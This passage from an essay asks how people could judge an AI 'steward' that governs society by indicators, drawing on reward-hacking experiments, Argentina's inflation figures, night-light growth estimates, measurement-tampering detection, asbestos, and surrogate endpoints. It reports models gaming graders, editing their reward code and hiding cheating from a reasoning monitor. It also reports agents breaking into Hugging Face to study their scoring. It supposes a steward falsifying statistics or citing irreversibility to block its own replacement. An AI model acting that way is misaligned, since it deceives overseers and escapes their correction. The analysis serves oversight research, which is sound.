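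Giving partial credit within each group worked about as well as requiring every criterion to hold, with a score of 36.3, and so did a single overall score. The strict rule may therefore not be what helped. Under all three methods, no criterion earns a reward on its own. In science, regrouping the original criteria recovered little, and the researchers had to rewrite them as well. In writing, the held-out score rose by 16 points even with a simple sum, so training on a checklist does not always do harm.

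The best medical result came when the researchers trained the model to imitate good answers to the same kind of question instead of training it to optimize a score. Its score on the physicians' criteria rose to 66.3, but it did worse on a medical exam and a science test.

### More graders and random omissions

Adding graders instead of criteria has had similar results. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) built groups of five reward models, which predict how much people will like an answer. When they used the average score of the five to choose among candidate summaries, the chosen summaries beat the original model's 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% when they used a single reward model. But all five reward models had learned from ordinary answers, and they overrated some of the same features in unusual ones. About 8% of answers in the human-rated data for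 an assistant were in list form, but after the assistant was trained to raise the average score of the five, about half of its answers were.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, found that four evaluators were no better than one at preventing a late collapse in a model's accuracy. They trained the model on school mathematics by rewarding it when an evaluator judged its answer correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write empty assurances that its answer must be right. Four evaluators gave a smoother reward, but the model found assurances that most of them accepted. Showing the evaluator the true answer in 1% of its checks largely prevented the collapse.

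In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried making the checklist less predictable by leaving out a random part of it at every training step. With the full checklist, a stronger judge's score for the medical model peaked at 31.2% and then declined, while the training grader's score climbed to 72%. Leaving out about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine, and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The scores still declined, but by less. In science, the drop from the peak was 16.4 points, compared with 21.5 with the full checklist. In medicine, leaving out 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than leaving out none.

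Omitting criteria at random works less well when a checklist contains near-duplicates. If three criteria measure the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being omitted, all three are omitted only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by omitting near-duplicates together, but they trained each version only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### From chatbots to governments

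These experiments used models with between 220 million and 32 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems. The models mostly answered single questions, and other AI models did most of the judging. The effect sizes therefore cannot be used to estimate how much a steward would damage what its scorecard omits.

Some of the reasons behind the results apply at any scale. Correlated errors limit how much averaging helps, whether the judges are chatbots or statistical offices, and in either setting a good result can offset a bad one when scores are summed. Mahmoud and colleagues also found the problem in larger models, where false credit under the weak grader grew by about as much at 14 and 32 billion parameters as at 7 billion.

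Governments have one advantage, because a chatbot can meet many criteria just by mentioning something, but a steward cannot save children that way. The checklist results are therefore a better guide to indicators of activity, such as how many safety plans a ministry has published, than to a true count of deaths. However, a steward could change the world that its indicators describe, and it could search for weaknesses in them far more thoroughly than these models did.

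### Floors instead of sums

People could set a floor for each indicator and require the steward to meet every one. The Human Development Index's geometric mean makes a loss in one component harder to offset with a gain in another, while a floor rules out any trade that would push an indicator below it. Failure clauses could also help, for example by not counting a fall in infant deaths if officials had pressed women into abortions.

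The main cost is false alarms. Suppose a good steward really meets 20 floors, but sampling error gives each a 5% chance of appearing to fail. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one appears to fail is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

People could make each test more lenient, so that the overall chance of a false alarm was 5%. But if the errors follow a bell curve, a test that originally had a 91% chance of catching a given real decline would then have only a 58% chance of catching it.

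It would be better to keep the original tests and survey again wherever one fails, as with small groups. If an alarm requires a test to fail on two independent samples, the overall chance of a false alarm is about 5%, and the chance of catching the same decline is 83%. The second survey takes time, and it cannot correct a fault in the method that both surveys share.

All-or-nothing scoring also removes the incentive to do well once one floor is out of reach. If an epidemic makes the mortality floor impossible to meet, closing the schools won't further lower the score of a steward judged only on whether it meets every floor. The medical model had a related problem when the researchers merged all its criteria into one group. About two-thirds of the time, all the answers it tried for a question earned the same reward, so it had nothing to learn from. Separate penalties for failing on health,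 education and political freedom would preserve some incentive.

### Held-out and rotating indicators

A held-out indicator is one that the steward gets no reward for improving. People keep it to check whether gains on other indicators are real. The physicians' criteria served this purpose for the medical model. If people had seen only the model's checklist coverage, they would have thought it had improved.

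A held-out indicator stops working as a held-out check once people act on it. If people dismiss a steward because trust between neighbours has collapsed, the next steward has a reason to make the trust survey look good. People would therefore need a supply of new indicators, or would have to keep some secret.

In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) discusses secrecy, random selection and choosing measures after the fact as defences against gaming, and warns that they can reduce fairness, transparency and trust. Unfairness to the steward may not matter much, but a committee with a secret list could condemn or excuse any steward it chose. It could reduce this danger by sealing the list in advance and publishing it with the verdict. The steward might still guess roughly what was on the list, which would do little harm if it responded by looking after everything people might plausibly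 check. If it could guess the exact items, the secrecy would no longer prevent gaming.

With rotation, the full list of indicators does not have to be secret. Auditors could publish 50 indicators and draw five by lottery each year. But if the steward's score is the average of those five, its expected score equals the average of all 50. A steward that maximizes its expected score would therefore choose the same policy as if it were scored on all 50. Random omission also had little effect on the average incentive in the chatbot experiments, so any benefit there probably came from making shortcuts harder to learn. A steward that already understood the whole list might not have that difficulty.

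Rotation works better when combined with floors. If failing any audited floor would remove the steward from its position, a steward that neglects one of the 50 indicators has a 10% chance of removal each year and a 65% chance over ten years. However, a bad steward might still keep its position for a decade, and auditors must be ready to measure all 50 indicators. They also lose continuous records unless they keep measuring the indicators they do not draw. Rotation does not protect a value missing from the list of 50.

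### Judgement without a checklist

People can notice things that nobody thought to list. The checkers who worked without a checklist, for example, noticed that the medical answers had become worse overall. Similarly, randomly chosen citizens could spend time in a town, talk to whomever they liked and report in their own words on how life there was going.

Open-ended judgement can also be erratic. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two AI judges compared trained and untrained models' science answers without a checklist. One preferred the untrained model about 1% of the time and the other about 90%. Human visitors would disagree too, and their reports would be expensive to collect and hard to compare between years. The visitors could also share errors if they had all learned about the country from the steward, or approve of the steward because it had misled them.

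A few thorough investigations might therefore be more useful than another hundred statistics. Investigators could choose one town in a hundred by lottery, spend months finding out how people there had fared, and compare their findings with the official indicators. The mathematics experiment gives some reason for optimism, because knowing the truth in 1% of cases helped a lot. But those problems had an answer key, and investigators would have to defend their judgments of whether a town's people had lived well without one.

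## When the steward controls the statistics

Investigators can compare what they find in a town with the official indicators, but the steward may have produced those indicators itself. It could lower infant mortality by pressing women into ending risky pregnancies, and the official rate would then be accurate but misleading. It could also lower only the official rate by recording newborn deaths as fetal deaths, as Cuban officials may have done.

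False records and coercion need different remedies. An honest recount of infant deaths would expose the false records, but it would confirm the low rate that coercion had produced. To discover the coercion, someone would have to ask women whether they had a choice. A steward that controls the records will often find it easier to delete deaths from a database than to cure the diseases that cause them.

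### Argentina's inflation figures

The officials in Ryazan lied to superiors who could have checked their figures. A government that runs its own statistical office has no superior to check it, and Argentina's government almost certainly took advantage of this to understate inflation from 2007.

Argentina's annual inflation passed 12% in 2006 and became a political problem. Cavallo (2021), in *Real Time Inflation Measurement*, notes that the government tried to find out which shops the statistical office, INDEC, sampled for prices. In January 2007 the government intervened in INDEC.

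Alberto Cavallo, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found prices that the government did not collect. From October 2007 to March 2011, his software visited supermarket websites in five Latin American countries every day and recorded the price of everything on sale, about 21,000 products per shop. Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, turned these prices into an index in two steps:

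1. Within each category, such as milk, take the geometric mean of the price changes. If one carton goes up by 10% and another stays the same, the category rises by √(1.10 × 1.00) − 1, or about 4.9%.
2. Average the categories, using the weights in the country's official index where possible.

The other four countries provided a test of the method. In all of them the online index followed the official one fairly closely over the whole period.

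| Average annual inflation, supermarket goods | Online prices | Official figures |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Venezuela | 27.4% | 29.4% |
| Argentina | 20.1% | 8.4% |

Cavallo tested innocent explanations for the Argentine gap by repeating the comparison with a second supermarket that sold only online to richer customers, with only the goods under price controls, and with 45 basic foods that he matched to the official basket for measuring extreme poverty. A large gap remained each time. The official rate still rose and fell in step with the online rate, and dividing the online rate by three reproduced the official rate quite well, so anyone who looked only at the ups and downs would have seen nothing wrong.

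The false price index also distorted other indicators. Using online prices, Cavallo estimated that 25.9% of Argentines were poor in early 2011, compared with the official 9.9%. Economic growth would have been about 0.5% a year, compared with the official 10%. The growth estimate is rough because it assumes that every price in the economy rose as fast as supermarket prices.

Exposure did not lead to a quick correction. According to Business Insider's *The IMF Has Put Argentina On The Road To The Worst Punishment*, the government fined statisticians who published rival figures. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) must supply it with accurate data. According to the IMF's *Press Release No. 16/497* (2016), it found Argentina in breach of that duty in July 2011, more than four years after the intervention. The IMF (2013) then censured the country, and it lifted the censure only in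 November 2016.

Governments can also influence a price index without falsifying prices. In early 2026, Argentina's index still reflected what people bought in 2004, with DVDs and landline phones among the key items, according to Fortune's *Argentina's 5 straight months of surging inflation undercount the severity, economists say* (2026). INDEC had planned to switch to a basket from 2017–18 that February. The government postponed the change, and the head of INDEC resigned over the delay, according to Reuters' *In Argentina, inflation data dispute kindles fears of political meddling* (2026).

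The American Statistical Association's *LinkedIn post on Argentina CPI situation* (2026) called the delay interference. The government said it had "nothing to hide" and had wanted to wait until it had tamed inflation, according to the Buenos Aires Times (2026). The old index may have been misleading even if every price in it was correct. A steward that chose the definitions could make any indicator misleading in the same way.

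### Checking growth against lights at night

Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, looked for exaggeration across many countries. He compared the economic growth that governments reported with the growth in their countries' light at night, which satellites record and governments cannot easily alter. The data covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, and Freedom House's ratings measured how authoritarian each government was. In simplified form, he estimated

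growth in reported income = (a + b × degree of authoritarianism) × growth in light

If every government were honest, and light tracked output equally well everywhere, the same increase in light would go with the same increase in reported income in autocracies and democracies. Martinez found that reported income rose more in autocracies. For example, if 10% more light goes with 3% more reported income in democracies, an autocracy with the same increase in light would report about 4% more.

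His main estimate is that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35%. In an example from the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, a government reports true growth of 2% as 2.7%. At those rates, an economy that grew by 49% over twenty years would appear to have grown by 70%.

Martinez never observed anyone changing a figure. He inferred manipulation from the gap, and the inference fails if growth affects light differently in autocracies for reasons other than manipulation. His best reply is that the gap was wider in years of low growth and before elections, when a government has more reason to exaggerate, as he reports in a 2018 version of the study. Differences in urbanisation, electrification or economic structure did not account for the gap.

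Night light is a rather crude guide to economic activity, however. *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth* (Gibson, Kim and Li, 2024) notes that the satellites pass over at about 1:30 or 3 in the morning, after most evening business has ended. In American counties, economic growth was associated with an increase in the area that was lit but hardly at all with its brightness. Night light would therefore reflect a new suburb with street lights but not a diner that stayed open until nine. The relationship between light and output also changed with the size of the area, the period and the satellite, and in the United States light was decreasing while the economy grew.

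The criticism is aimed mainly at researchers who estimate the relationship in one setting and apply it in another, often to much smaller areas. Martinez compared whole countries, so the criticism does not refute him, but it makes the exact figure of 35% less certain than the finding that the gap grows when governments have more to gain.

Democratic governments sometimes overstate growth too. Ho Fai Chan and colleagues, who also used night lights, found that when democratic governments overstated growth by about 1%, voters' support for them then rose by about 0.5%. To the extent that democracies exaggerate, Martinez's estimate covers only the extra exaggeration in autocracies. It is also an average, so it cannot show that any particular government lied.

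### When every measurement reports success

Cavallo and Martinez each had a measurement that the government had not altered. AI researchers have studied the harder case in which an AI tampers with every measurement, so that all of them indicate success even though the intended outcome did not occur. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI that is rewarded when the software it writes passes certain tests. The AI could alter the tests so that they always pass.

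The researchers built four collections of examples, each with several measurements of one outcome. They deliberately created the false successes rather than training an AI to tamper.

| Collection | Outcome that matters | Measurements | How all of them can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault (short programs) | The diamond is still in the vault | Shine, hardness and a printed list of contents | A hard rock replaces the diamond, and the program alters the other two readings |
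| Stories about an AI with a profit target | The company really has the money | An auditor checks the bank's website, calls the bank and studies the transactions | The AI deceives the auditor |
| Rules for rewriting a text | The text meets a condition that triggers three changes | Whether the rewritten text has three features | Other rules add similar features |
| Small computer programs | The program is correct | Whether it passes each test | A wrong program happens to pass them all |

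In the last collection, for instance, a program that should add two numbers doubles the first instead. It passes if the only tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

A detector had to separate real successes from false ones without access to the true answers. It could learn from simple cases, in which people could follow what happened and rule out tampering, and from harder cases, in which only the measurements were available. In one method, the researchers trained a detector to recognise what the harder cases with conflicting measurements had in common, since a conflict suggests that something has interfered with at least one measurement. They then applied the detector to cases where every measurement was positive.

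Roger and colleagues scored each detector by how often it rated a real success above a false one, so guessing would score 50%. On the stories, the method based on disagreement did best but was far from perfect, and some simpler methods tended to rate the false successes higher. The disagreement method also beat the simple methods on the rewritten texts. On the small programs, no method came close to a detector trained on the true answers. On the diamonds, four methods beat the simple ones, but the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a detector trained on the true answers.

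The method relies on the tamperer sometimes failing and leaving its measurements inconsistent, which a highly capable steward might rarely do. Even a good detector would also raise many false alarms if tampering were rare. Suppose the steward falsified the figures of one town in 100, and the detector flagged 90% of those towns and 10% of the honest ones. Only one flagged town in twelve would have false figures, and people would still have to visit the flagged towns to find out which ones did.

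In later experiments, models cheated without being told to. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game, beginning with flattery. In a small fraction of later trials it edited the code that calculated its reward, which nobody had trained it to do. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor was much better at catching cheating when it could read the other model's written reasoning than when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalised the monitored model for reasoning that revealed cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and continued to cheat.

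### Agents that attend to their scoring

By 2026 cheating by the leading models was making it difficult to measure what they could do. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In June 2026 METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. METR could account only for the cheating it had noticed.

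In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After investigating, METR judged in August that the agents seemed motivated mainly by a wish to understand how the evaluation scored them.

Neither report concerns statistics about people's lives, and METR inferred the agents' motive from their behavior and reasoning. An agent can also study a scorer in order to do well honestly. But people can no longer safely assume that a capable system will ignore how they measure its results. A steward investigating how statisticians count deaths would have a much easier time than the agents did, since it might already employ the statisticians.

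### Which checks would survive

A separate statistics body helps only if the ruler cannot take it over. After the 1937 Soviet census produced unwelcome results, the government executed the officials in charge. A steward could take over the body without violence if it appointed the statisticians or controlled their budget. In Argentina's case, much of the pressure came from abroad, through MIT and the IMF. If a steward governed every country, there would be nobody abroad to apply that pressure.

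Publishing detailed data might help outsiders notice false figures. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) compared cities' ranks for reported output with their ranks for light at night. A city that was 5th for output but 20th for light would score 15, a sign of possible exaggeration. Scores were lower in cities where social media articles about the local economy gave specific figures, but not where the articles gave none. More honest cities may publish more, so the figures may not have caused the difference.

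Physical measurements are useful if they are harder to fake than the real result is to produce. Night light only partly meets this standard. Gibson and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers lit up patches of wilderness to test a satellite. They needed a bank of 1,000-watt lamps, and the satellite detected the light on only half the nights. Faking light this way would be hard for a small town but not for a steward that runs the electricity grid. If people began to judge the steward by light, it could illuminate empty fields. Faking the heights of a thousand children would be much harder if independent visitors chose and measured them.

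Household surveys can expose a large falsehood cheaply. If 25.9% of Argentines were poor, a random sample of 1,000 people would probably have given a figure between 23% and 29%, far above the official 9.9%. Interviewers would have had to record people's incomes and the prices they actually paid. A survey of that size could not detect that the government had reported one year's growth as 2.7% when it was 2%. The sample would also have to stay secret, because a steward that knew which households were in it could treat them better. The Argentine government had tried to find out which shops INDEC sampled.

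Rival data collectors make it harder to tamper with all the statistics at once. Issues in Science and Technology recommends several evaluators with different incentives, so that no single interest can capture them all. But as with a long list of indicators, this works only if their errors are independent. If every collector used AI tools from the same source, and there was a 5% chance that the tools altered the data in the same way, the chance that every collector was wrong would be at least 5%, however many there were.

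A separate statistical office that relied on the steward's AI tools would be independent only in law. Satellite images would not provide an independent check if the same AI processed them. Data collectors could test the tools on records they had already verified, but a tool that detected the test might give accurate results only during it. Buying tools from competing companies would be better, as long as no company had trained its models on another's output.

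Checks that people can carry out without AI are the most likely to survive. Interviewers can draw addresses with dice, write answers on paper and add up the totals by hand. Neighbours know whose child died, and anyone can see whether a school has a roof. Some software would also be safe to use. Cavallo's index needed only a program that copied and averaged prices, and a person can read every line of such a program, though it would still record false prices if the steward controlled the websites. Paper surveys are slow and expensive, and interviewers cannot detect some harms, such as traces of poison in drinking water. For those, people would need laboratory instruments that they could check without the steward's help.

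## Irreversible and delayed harms

Accurate statistics count only harm that has already happened. The argument from good figures therefore depends on its fifth premise, that harm shows up early enough for people to act on it. Some harms take decades to appear. A disaster can be likely in the long run without having happened yet. People can also slowly lose the power to change course while their lives keep improving.

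### Harm that takes decades to appear

Mesothelioma is a cancer that almost always comes from breathing asbestos fibres. According to *Mesothelioma Statistics for Great Britain 2024* (2024), published by HSE, the country's workplace safety regulator, at least thirty years typically pass between first exposure and the disease. Most people dying of it now were exposed during the heavy industrial use of asbestos between 1950 and 1980.

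Britain banned the most dangerous types of asbestos in 1985 and the rest in 1999, according to Human Focus' *Asbestos-Related Disease Deaths 2024*. Deaths from mesothelioma still averaged 2,508 a year between 2011 and 2020. In 2024, 25 years after the full ban, mesothelioma killed 2,146 people, according to Weightmans' *Mesothelioma deaths continue to fall*. Someone who judged governments by each year's deaths would have approved of those that let builders use asbestos in the 1950s and blamed those in power after the ban.

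Suppose a steward introduced a cheap insulation that cut heating bills and winter deaths, but gave 1% of the people who breathed its dust a fatal disease thirty years later. Life expectancy would rise, and the steward would do well in its first two ten-year reviews. If a million more people breathed the dust each year, 30 million would have done so by the time the first of them died. About 300,000 deaths would then be unavoidable, even if the steward removed the insulation that day.

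British Safety Council's *Asbestos a growing challenge for the future* notes that doctors knew the risks of asbestos by the mid-1920s, but the public remained largely unaware of them until the early 1990s. National death rates were therefore not the first warning. For harms of this kind, people's ability to publish and act on what specialists know matters more than good mortality figures.

### Twenty years without a catastrophe

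Now suppose that a steward has ruled for twenty years without a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war. If the risk is the same every year and the years are independent, the chance of n years without one is (1 − yearly risk)ⁿ. To find the highest risk that fits the record reasonably well, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

(1 − risk)²⁰ = 0.05, so risk = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

If the yearly risk were higher than 14%, twenty clean years in a row would occur less than one time in twenty. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of clean years, which gives 15% here. By the same rule, ruling out a risk above 0.1% a year takes about 3,000 clean years.

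Eypasch and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons who reported perfect safety records for keyhole surgery (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995). No patient in the published series they examined had lost a limb or died because the surgeon damaged a major blood vessel. Yet the largest series was compatible with up to 4 such injuries per 1,000 operations, and the smallest with up to 120 per 1,000.

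A clean record is weak evidence because quite dangerous stewards would often have one too.

| Yearly risk of catastrophe | Chance of 20 years without one | Chance of at least one in a century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 10% |
| 1% | 82% | 63% |
| 5% | 36% | 99% |

Someone might initially think it equally likely that a steward poses no risk of irreversible harm and that it poses a 1% risk each year. After twenty years without such harm, they would be only 55% confident that it poses no risk.

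The 14% is an upper limit and should not be used as a best guess. Treating it as the true risk would imply a 95% chance of a catastrophe in the next twenty years, even though the past twenty had none. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can backfire when used in later calculations. It recommends using whatever else is known about the risk, because supposedly neutral starting points give conflicting answers. If every level of risk is assumed to be equally likely beforehand, the chance of a catastrophe in year 21 is 4.5%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard starting point, gives 2.4%.

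Much longer records exist for natural dangers. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use our species' survival for at least 200,000 years to calculate that the risk of natural extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. They add that this long survival offers no such guarantee about dangers our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear war. Rule by an AI would be another new danger, with no earlier record from which to estimate its risk.

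### Histories that nobody survives to record

Past outcomes may also mislead because nobody can look back on a catastrophe that killed everyone. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who estimate such risks from the past will underestimate them. In their example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Of 1,000 such planets, 500 would have no eruption and 50 would have one and survive. Only 50 of the 550 planets with anyone left, or one in eleven, would have an eruption in their past. The true risk of 50% is 5.5 times as high. This factor is larger for deadlier events and infinite for an event that nobody could survive.

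The arithmetic is right, but Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that it does not make the historical record misleading. Survivors know how often eruptions happened and that they survived, and their survival is evidence that eruptions are rare. Suppose the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 on a million planets and 1 in 11 on another million. On both kinds of planet, life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption.

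| After eleven periods | Risk of 1 in 2 | Risk of 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Planets where life survives | 1,393 | 391,000 |
| Of these, planets with exactly one eruption | 537 | 38,600 |

A history with one eruption is about four times as common among survivors on the dangerous planets (39%) as among survivors on the safer ones (10%), which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. But the safer planets have 281 times as many survivors, so about 72 in 73 of the planets with this history are of the safer kind. Survivors who find one eruption in their past should therefore believe that the risk is close to the frequency they observe.

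Thomas acknowledges that part of his argument depends on a disputed question about how to reason when you might have been someone else. A forum post, *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, argues that both main rival answers to that question lead to his conclusion. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took the worry more seriously, but correcting for it at most doubled their limits in their simplest model, where the ability to do science arises by chance. This is because, if extinction were frequent, the few species that became scientists would have done so early and would see only a short past. The correction became large only if science always took a long, fixed time to develop, which they thought implausible.

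The main weakness of a steward's twenty-year record is that it is short. Survivorship bias could also occur. If ten regions each had their own steward and three of those regions collapsed along with their archives, researchers who studied only the other seven would find seven perfect records.

### Losing the power to change course

Some losses never appear as an event. For example, Kulveit and colleagues think rising incomes might hide a gradual loss of human influence. Wages have made up about 60% of American national income for over a century. Suppose national income rose tenfold while the share going to wages fell to 10%, and AI systems came to control the rest. Total wages would rise by two-thirds, from 60% of the original national income to 100% of it, and living standards would probably improve. But people would be bidding for land and energy against systems with nine times their income.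 Kulveit and colleagues warn that even necessities could eventually become unaffordable.

People have escaped from many systems that looked permanent, including the Soviet one. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that those systems still needed people, so they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet people's basic needs. An economy that ran without people could keep going even if it failed to meet those needs.

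Handing over decisions does not by itself do permanent damage. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count humanity as permanently disempowered only if it has lost both its influence over the long-term future and any realistic way of getting it back. They note that this could happen while people remained alive and prosperous. By this definition, two countries that had given a steward the same powers and had identical health and income figures would be in different positions if only one could still replace the steward. People might discover this difference only when they tried to replace it.

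### When early signs mislead

If the outcomes that matter arrive too late, people could watch for early signs that predict them, which medical researchers call surrogates. A 1980s trial of heart drugs became the standard warning about relying on surrogates.

Doctors knew that people with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, and they had drugs that suppressed the irregular beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect the drugs to save lives. A pilot study of 500 patients gave encouraging results but was too small to detect any effect on deaths, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. The full trial began enrolling patients in June 1987.

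The researchers first gave every patient the drugs and kept only those whose irregular beats fell by 80–90%, as 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial* explains. The treatment worked in all of these patients by the measure doctors used at the time. The researchers then randomly assigned them to stay on a drug or take a placebo. In 1989 they stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these two drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, according to Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991).

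| Cause of death | On the drugs | On placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |

The drugs more than doubled the death rate, from 3.5% to 8.3%, and most of the extra deaths came from the problem the drugs were meant to control. Fainting, angina and new nonfatal heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so tracking these milder events would not have revealed the danger. A doctor who gave the drugs to fifty patients would have seen their heartbeats improve and about four of them die instead of two, and could easily have attributed the extra deaths to chance.

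The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, which also increased deaths soon after patients started taking it. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that doctors should no longer use treatments designed only to suppress these irregular beats.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate: a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the real outcome. The most demanding condition for this is that

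P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

In other words, once you know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment they had doesn't help you predict the outcome. The heart drugs did not meet this condition. If they had affected survival only by reducing irregular beats, and fewer irregular beats meant fewer deaths, they would have saved lives. They must have harmed patients in some other way, and the researchers did not know how.

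A single surrogate rarely captures everything a treatment does, so in 2019 the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several into a "surrogate index". Researchers use older data to find a formula that predicts the late outcome from the early results together. They then apply it to people in a new experiment and compare the predictions for those who had the treatment and those who did not. In a Californian job training programme, employment over the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years.

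Suppose past data showed that each extra year of schooling was associated with half a year of extra life, and each extra point on a test of children's health with 0.1 years. If regions with the steward had two more years of schooling and scored ten points higher on the test than regions without it, the steward's estimated effect on the index would be 2 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.1 = 2 extra years of life.

The method needs Prentice's condition to hold for the whole set of early results, and the steward with the dangerous insulation would violate it. The method also assumes that early results predict late ones as they did in the old data. That assumption would probably fail under a new kind of ruler, because all the old data come from societies that humans ran. Educated people may have lived longer partly because they got better jobs and could make officials listen to them. If a steward did most of the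 work and ignored complaints, the same schooling might lengthen people's lives much less. Researchers could not correct the formula until some people had lived most of their lives under a steward, and by then researchers would no longer need a surrogate.

### The value of waiting

When a decision's outcome is uncertain, it may be better to wait. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis omits the value of keeping options open when a choice cannot be undone and people will know more later. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value.

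Suppose a steward could release a genetically engineered mosquito that would spread across a continent and replace the kind that carries malaria. Nobody could undo the release. It would save 20,000 lives in the first ten years. After that, it would be equally likely to save another 100,000 lives or to upset the food chain and cause 80,000 deaths. Ten years of laboratory research would reveal which.

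- **Release it now:** 20,000 + 0.5 × 100,000 − 0.5 × 80,000 = 30,000 lives saved on average.
- **Wait ten years without doing the research, then release it:** 0.5 × 100,000 − 0.5 × 80,000 = 10,000.
- **Wait, do the research, and release it only if it is safe:** 0.5 × 100,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 50,000.

Waiting is better. The quasi-option value is the 40,000 lives by which the third figure exceeds the second, and it outweighs the 20,000 lives lost by waiting. An analyst who ignored what people could learn would compare only the first two figures and recommend releasing the mosquito now.

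Waiting would also do irreversible harm, because those 20,000 people would die. The calculation includes their deaths, and it can favor releasing the mosquito now. If the chance of disaster is b, waiting avoids an expected loss of 80,000 × b lives but loses 20,000, so it is worthwhile only if b is above 25%. At 10%, releasing the mosquito now would save 102,000 lives on average, and waiting would save only 90,000. Waiting is also pointless if nobody would learn anything in the meantime. People might learn more from a trial on one remote island than from ten years in the laboratory, if they could confine the mosquitoes there.

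If the worst outcome is the death of all eight billion people, waiting would be worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster was above 1 in 400,000. Nobody could estimate so small a chance from experience, and almost any bold policy might carry a risk that large. A steward could therefore use this argument to block anything it disliked, including its own replacement. But giving a steward authority may also be irreversible. If so, quasi-option value is a reason to begin with a trial that people can end.

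### What to record before the harm appears

Some of what determines the future is already measurable today, though people independent of the steward would have to do the measuring.

Evaluators could keep a register of commitments that are hard to reverse, such as a treaty with no exit clause, the release of a new organism or the closure of the last hospital that could run without the steward. Almost every decision is irreversible to some extent, so the register should include estimates of how long each commitment would take to undo and what that would cost. Evaluators could test these estimates by occasionally trying to reverse a minor commitment.

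Evaluators could count a hazard against the steward when it creates the hazard, rather than when people die. If 100,000 workers each acquire a 2% chance of a fatal disease, the accounts would show 2,000 expected deaths in the year of exposure. This works only for risks that somebody already suspects. For other risks, a record of who was exposed to which new substances, and when, would help later researchers trace a disease to its cause.

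Running down **reserves**, such as stored food, spare generating capacity and vaccines, improves present figures. A country with a year's supply of food in store could eat a twelfth more than it grew each year for twelve years, and its nutrition figures would look excellent until the stores were empty.

**Near misses** can say much more than a clean record about the risk of a rare disaster. Suppose that in twenty years a dangerous virus got past every barrier but the last in ten laboratory accidents, and tests showed that the last barrier fails one time in twenty. The yearly risk of an escape would be about

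(10 ÷ 20) × (1 ÷ 20) = 2.5%

At that rate, an escape within a century is 92% likely, although the record shows none so far. The estimate depends heavily on the test of the last barrier and on whether laboratories report their accidents. If people punish a steward for near misses, it might stop recording them, so inspectors should compare the reports with the laboratories' own alarm logs.
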